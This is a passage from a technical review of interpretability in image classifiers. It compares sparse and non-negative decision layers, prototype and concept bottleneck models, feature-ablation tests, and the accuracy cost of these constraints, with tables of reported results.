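Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them. Even these tests depend on automated scoring, because a heatmap method determines the right place to click and CLIP is used to score the descriptions. The broad order of the networks stayed the same when the researchers used other scoring methods.

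### Prototype classifiers and BNDL

There appears to be no human study of BNDL. Hu and colleagues support their claim that it is more interpretable with SEPIN scores and example heatmaps. The closest human studies are of prototype classifiers, which also explain a decision as a sum of contributions from recognizable parts. None of the studies below isolates the effect of non-negative weights.

The results for early prototype classifiers are discouraging. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw explanations from ProtoPNet answered 51.5% of questions correctly, not significantly better than guessing. With ProtoConcepts, which illustrates a prototype with several image patches, the figure was 62.1%. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users judged how useful each prototype was for identifying its class. They found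 only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fully useful, and only 20% of the prototypes from ProtoTree, another classifier.

The way a prototype is displayed can also mislead people. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, point out that ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the active region. If that region is scattered across the background, the rectangle may also contain the bird, so a viewer may think the prototype detects the bird. They outline the active region itself instead. They also argue that people should judge separately whether a prototype is recognizable, whether it resembles the matching part of a new image, and whether the whole decision makes sense.

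*Tell me why* (2025) comes closer to measuring mixing. For each prototype, its user study used 50 images chosen at random from those in which the prototype affected the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted one category, such as "breast" or "beak", and 17 prototypes were completely consistent. Random images can reveal weaker triggers that would not appear among the strongest examples. However, a category can still be too broad to reveal mixing. For example, "human" covers faces, hands and clothes.

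### Removing a feature

In a decision layer, setting a feature to zero lowers each logit by exactly that feature's contribution, so this test can't contradict a correct list of contributions. Hu and colleagues emphasize that the features used by BNDL's sparse layer fully determine the model's behaviour, which is also true of the features in a dense layer.

Removing features is more informative about whether the final decision depends on one feature or many. Wong and colleagues report that setting a single feature to zero corrects over 30% of the errors of a sparse ImageNet layer. For the adversarially trained network, the figure was 26%, or 5,673 photographs.

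They then asked annotators whether a picture of the responsible feature matched the misclassified photograph, without telling them either class. Annotators said yes in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought the responsible feature matched the photograph better than the feature that most favoured the correct class.

Someone who wants to repair a model by removing features first has to find which ones to remove. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a user study of this task. The researchers added misleading patches to bird photographs before training a ProtoPNet, and users were supposed to remove the 27 of its 1,509 prototypes that clearly detected the patches.

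A large effect from removing a feature shows that the model uses the feature, but not that the feature is unmixed. In the mixed fur-and-snow layer, removing $z_1$ from the image with fur 1 and snow 2 lowers the husky logit from 1 to $-2$. With separate features for fur and snow, removing the fur feature lowers the logit only from 1 to 0. The mixed feature has the larger effect because its contribution includes snow.

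A small effect doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant either. If several features carry the same evidence, removing any one of them may not change the decision. This may have happened in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), which studies a ConvNeXt that distinguishes 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 entries on the activations just before the network averages them over 49 image positions.

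He chose eight entries that seemed to detect recognizable parts, such as landing gear or windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. He either suppressed the entry or blurred part of the photograph. The table gives averages over the eight entries.

| Change | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the entry at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
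| Suppress the entry at every position | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur the strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur the strongest patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same kind | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a random entry everywhere had almost no effect, so the classifier does use the chosen entries, if only slightly. Blurring a region removes everything visible there and changes many entries at once, so the 22% measures the importance of the region and doesn't show that the classifier uses the chosen entries more. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several entries and positions, and proposes suppressing groups of related entries.

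The entries were also mixed to some extent. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s. The entry with the largest effect when suppressed everywhere, a drop of 0.237, responded to wings and the areas around engines on Boeing 747s. Its effect on the logit does not show whether it detects one part or several. Sharma picked the eight entries by hand, so they may not be typical of the dictionary.

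### Changing the input

Changing the input tests the description of a feature as well as its weight. Wong and colleagues replaced words in a sentiment classifier's input that activate a feature with words that have the opposite effect on it. Changing "likable" to "irritating" in one sentence lowered the positive sentiment score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such replacements reversed the label in 73.1% of cases with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. Almost any sentiment classifier would react to "irritating", so the difference between the layers is more informative than either figure. This difference suggests that the words listed for the sparse layer's features are a better guide to its decisions than those listed for the dense layer's.

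They also edited photographs to add patterns that annotators had identified. Adding water made the sparse ImageNet model predict "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence made it predict "ballplayer". These edits confirm that the model responds to the patterns, but a feature that detects water could also detect something unrelated.

Testing for mixing also requires edits that should leave the feature unchanged. If a feature supposedly detects only fur, adding snow to the photograph without covering the animal shouldn't affect it. In the fur-and-snow layer, this edit would change $z_1$, showing that it is mixed, even though the husky logit would stay the same.

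## What the constraints cost in accuracy

A constraint reduces the set of decision layers that training can choose from, so it can't lower the minimum training loss. Accuracy on new inputs can still rise, because a layer with less freedom is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. Lasso's accuracy improved in this way when Lachapelle and colleagues trained it on only 25 examples. Constraints are still commonly expected to reduce accuracy. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The size of this trade-off should depend on how much of the network can adapt to the constraint.

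### Where a cost would come from

Sparse weights reduce accuracy when the layer has to drop features that carry information of their own. Suppose that huskies and wolves are equally common and that each of 100 features weakly distinguishes them, with class averages 0.3 standard deviations apart and independent Gaussian noise. A layer that adds up all 100 features classifies 93% of images correctly, while a layer limited to five classifies 63% correctly. If training can also change the feature extractor, the extractor can compute the sum inside a single feature, and a layer with one nonzero weight then reaches 93% too. That feature mixes 100 cues, so high accuracy under a sparsity constraint doesn't show that the features have separated.

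Requiring non-negative weights lowers accuracy when the layer needs to subtract one feature from another. Take the mixed features $z_1 = \text{fur} + \text{snow}$ and $z_2 = \text{snow}$, where fur and snow each appear in half of the images, independently. Suppose the correct label is "husky" whenever there is fur, and the layer predicts "husky" when the score $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + b$ is positive. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = -0.5$, it classifies every image correctly. If neither weight may be negative, an image with snow but no fur scores $w_1 + w_2 + b$, which is at least as high as the score of $w_1 + b$ for an image with fur but no snow. The layer must therefore misclassify at least one of these two kinds of image, each a quarter of the total, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

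Retraining can recover this lost accuracy by giving fur its own feature. In an ordinary classifier, requiring non-negative weights alone need not reduce accuracy, even with frozen features, because the softmax shift converts any decision layer into an exactly equivalent one with non-negative weights.

### Dense and constrained accuracy compared

Some researchers fit only a new last layer to frozen features, while others train features under the constraint. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains small layers of named concepts on top of a frozen network. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) trains a whole network to produce sparse, non-negative features. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) forbids negative weights in every layer.

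The table gives accuracy in percent. Each row compares a method with its own baseline, so differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Design | Dataset | Unconstrained | Constrained | What the constrained model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Frozen features | ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 20–30 features per class |
| Sparse layer fitted with glm-saga | Frozen features | ImageNet | 76.1 | 58.0 | 5 features per class |
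| QPM | Retrained features | ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.2 | 5 of 50 features per class |
| DINO-QPM | Trained adapter | CUB | 87.9 | 88.3 | 5 of 50 features per class |
| Shi and colleagues | Trained concept layers | ImageNet | 83.9 | 81.9 | 5 concepts per image and class |
| Non-negative cross-entropy | Trained features | ImageNet-100 | 76.1 | 78.6 | Not reported |
| ResNet-NMF | Trained features | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 23% of weights |
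| BNDL | Trained features | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 12% of weights |
| Qin and colleagues | Trained features | ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 0.66% of 55,296 features per image |
| Zimmermann and Loho | Every layer constrained | MNIST | 99.2 | 98.5 | Non-negative weights throughout |

### Frozen features

With frozen features, the accuracy lost depends heavily on how many features the layer may keep, as the first two rows show. Part of the smaller loss arose because Wong and colleagues chose to give up some accuracy for a sparser layer. Sparsity doesn't always reduce accuracy, since their sparse layer recognized insults better than the dense one did.

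Methods that factor frozen features lose accuracy through reconstruction error instead. The loss was small for FaCT and zero for DUNE, whose parts aren't sparse.

Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of discarding features. They ranked their concepts by how strongly the class names activate them, then either deleted all but the highest-ranked from the finished model or retrained the concept layers with only those.

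| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 of 4,751 | 63.93 | 69.33 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 4,751 | 76.56 | 77.54 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 4,751 | 81.75 | 80.38 |
| CUB | 50 of 370 | 10.10 | 38.62 |
| CUB | 200 of 370 | 48.62 | 60.16 |

With the full lists, accuracy was 81.74% on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB. More than half of the ImageNet concepts were therefore unnecessary. On CUB, where bird species differ in small details, deleting only 70 of the 370 concepts lowered accuracy by eight points. When few concepts remained, retraining recovered some of the loss but not all of it, perhaps because the underlying network stayed frozen and each concept also had to match its name.

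### Features trained under the constraint

Retraining the features for a layer with five features per class reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet from 18 points to about two (QPM row). The concept layers of Shi and colleagues also lost two points on ImageNet, and between 1.3 and 1.5 points when placed on four other frozen networks. On CUB, the loss with the original network was 9.5 points.

Their model has two such layers, one for images and one for text, which score the same list of concepts. If $u$ holds the concept scores of an image and $v_c$ those of the name of class $c$, with every negative score replaced by zero, the logit is

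$$s_c = e^{\tau}\,\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} u_i\, v_{ci}}{\|u\|\,\|v_c\|},$$

where the sum runs over the five largest products and $\tau$ is a trained constant. The text scores act as decision weights, so both features and weights are non-negative.

To test this design, Shi and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a sigmoid or squaring, or removed it entirely. They measured density by scaling each vector to length one and summing the absolute values of its entries. A vector with $m$ equal non-zero entries scores $\sqrt m$, so squaring the score gives a rough count of active concepts.

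| Function | Image score | Rough count | Text score | Rough count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 3,970 | 60.7 | 3,680 |
| Squaring | 58.8 | 3,460 | 23.5 | 550 |
| Sigmoid | 11.7 | 137 | 11.7 | 137 |
| ReLU | 2.7 | 7 | 5.7 | 32 |

Squaring also makes every score non-negative, but the image vectors stay almost as dense as they are without any constraint. The sparsity must come from the zeros the ReLU produces, not from non-negativity itself.

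The paper also says that the extra sparsity doesn't reduce accuracy, but the ablation includes no accuracy figures. The paper instead reports that the average similarity between an image and its best-matching class rose from 0.002 to 0.271, and interprets this as higher confidence. But a classifier's confidence depends on how far the best class is ahead of the others, and non-negative vectors tend to be more similar to all classes. It is therefore unknown whether non-negativity reduces this model's accuracy.

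### Equal accuracy with different concepts

A concept bottleneck model bases its decision on scores for named concepts, such as "wing colour black". In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested whether the concepts that such models use are present in the image. Their models select a few concepts for each image and set the others to zero. Precision is the share of selected concepts that human annotators had marked as present in that image.

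One of their models scored concepts by the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of the concept's name, while the other used a predictor trained on the annotations. The table compares the two models, with the same selection method and the larger of two CLIP networks for both. The datasets are CUB, which has 312 properties, and SUN, a collection of scenes, which has 102 properties.

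| Dataset | Source of concept scores | Accuracy (%) | Concepts selected | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Text similarity | 76.4 | 14 | 18.2 |
| CUB | Trained predictor | 77.5 | 11 | 53.8 |
| SUN | Text similarity | 62.0 | 29 | 13.1 |
| SUN | Trained predictor | 56.4 | 13 | 34.5 |

On CUB, the two models are almost equally accurate and sparse, but most of the concepts selected by the text-similarity model are wrong. In the two bird photographs the paper shows in detail, about 9% of all properties are present, so random selection would have about that precision.

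The selection step may explain how wrong concepts support accurate decisions. A learned matrix, trained to predict the species, chooses the concepts directly from CLIP's representation of the image. There are far more ways to choose 14 concepts out of 312 than there are species, so the choice alone could identify the bird, whatever the concepts are called. A standard concept bottleneck model, which keeps the concepts with the highest predicted scores, had a precision of 65.3% but an accuracy of only 61.7%. Requiring decisions to use correctly named concepts may therefore reduce accuracy much more than sparsity does.

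Panousis and Marcos define a score called Clarity as the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and the share of inactive concepts. On CUB, Clarity is 0.38 for the text-similarity model and 0.72 for the model with a trained predictor. In a study, 50 participants saw the concepts a model had selected and judged whether it had classified the image correctly. Their average trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. The reported p-values imply that only eight models were compared, which is too few to tell which correlation is stronger. Measuring trust also doesn't show whether the participants' judgements were right.

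### Sparse CLIP

CLIP learns to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's vector with the vector for each class name, so the class-name vectors act as decision weights. Qin and colleagues passed both vectors through a ReLU and increased their number of dimensions from 768 to 55,296. They trained on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs and concluded that interpretability need not reduce performance.

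Average accuracy over six classification datasets rose from 75.1% to 75.6%. The entire gain came from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The average over the other five fell from 76.6% to 76.4%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.9 points. The model also found the right caption for 59.9% of photographs, down from 62.7%, and the right photograph for 43.7% of captions, down from 45.5%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject, while captions often mention several.

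The model is less sparse than the figure of 0.66% active features implies. That percentage corresponds to about 365 features, and the average on ImageNet photographs was 469, more than half of the 768 in the dense model. Fewer features may contribute to a class score, since a feature contributes only if it is active for both the image and the class name.

The longer vectors add 14% to the parameters of the image network, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this explains the gains. In smaller experiments, the ReLU lowered accuracy at the original length, and longer vectors helped only with the ReLU. Added capacity could still have an effect, because without a ReLU the similarity between vectors $Px$ and $Qt$ depends on $x^\top (P^\top Q)\, t$, and the matrix $P^\top Q$ stays the same size however long the vectors are. Long vectors with a non-linear function that produces no zeros would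 be a fairer control.

The evidence for interpretability is also limited. Qin and colleagues measured the similarity among images that activate the same feature. Their sparser model scored 0.559, compared with 0.519 for a sparse autoencoder trained on another CLIP network, but they give no score for their own dense baseline. Some features remain mixed, including one that responds to both the word "conjunctivitis" and pictures of eye make-up.

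### Non-negative weights in every layer

If no weight in a network is negative, and its activation functions never decrease, making a pixel brighter can't lower any logit. Zimmermann and Loho trained such networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and report the median of ten runs. A small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.19% to 98.50%, nearly doubling its error rate from 0.81% to 1.50%. With only the first layer unconstrained, accuracy was 99.16%. This may be because detecting an edge means subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, which the first layer can do only with negative weights. A fully connected network lost 0.09 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

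The loss doesn't reflect a limit on what such networks can compute. Zimmermann and Loho use the identity

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

to rewrite a trained ReLU network, layer by layer, as a difference of two networks without negative weights. Every logit becomes $s_c = g_c - h_c$, and the predictions don't change. The paper stops there, but a softmax allows one more step. Adding $\sum_k h_k$ to every logit gives

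$$s_c' = g_c + \sum_{k \neq c} h_k ,$$

which contains no subtraction and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A non-negative network with about twice as many units, some of which take a maximum, can therefore match any ReLU classifier of images. The loss on MNIST must come from the network's size or its training.

The training settings may have favoured the constrained networks. Non-negative weights can make activations explode, so Zimmermann and Loho started all networks with small weights and penalized large ones. The unconstrained networks might do better with other settings.

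### Reported gains

Some reported gains are over other constrained models. Shi and colleagues report an improvement of 23.28 points over the average of four earlier concept-based methods, one of which reached only 18.94%, but their lead over the best of the four is 2.48 points. The number of concepts isn't quite comparable, because their model chooses five concepts separately for each image and class, while a sparse linear layer uses the same features for a class every time. The 36% average gain in *CI-CBM* is also over earlier interpretable methods, on a task where new classes are added in stages.

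Non-negative cross-entropy was more accurate than an unconstrained network, probably because it changes the path training takes. If so, longer training or other settings might make the unconstrained network just as accurate.

Non-negativity without the Bayesian parts accounts for only 2.1 of the 5.2 points that BNDL gained on CIFAR-100, and Hu and colleagues didn't test an unconstrained layer with BNDL's other additions. DINO-QPM's small gain is similarly hard to attribute to its constraints, because its baseline has no adapter.

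Zimmermann and Loho include the kind of control that these comparisons lack. On MNIST, the difference of two non-negative fully connected networks reached 98.55% accuracy, and a single unconstrained network reached 98.39%. The control, the difference of two unconstrained networks, reached 98.47%, so about half of this small gain came from using two networks.

### Which designs have a trade-off

It is well established, at least on ImageNet, that limiting each class to a few frozen features lowers accuracy. Non-negative weights alone don't lower it under a softmax. When the features are also trained, several networks with five features or concepts per decision lose one to two points on ImageNet, while the gains on smaller datasets don't yet have adequate controls. For networks with non-negative weights throughout, results on handwritten digits can't establish how much accuracy would be lost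 on photographs.

Imposing the constraints is different from unmixing the features, and nobody has measured how much accuracy is lost on ordinary photographs when features are unmixed. Measuring this would require comparing dense and constrained networks with equal capacity and training, and testing what each feature responds to. The concept bottleneck results suggest that unmixing features could reduce accuracy more than the constraints do.
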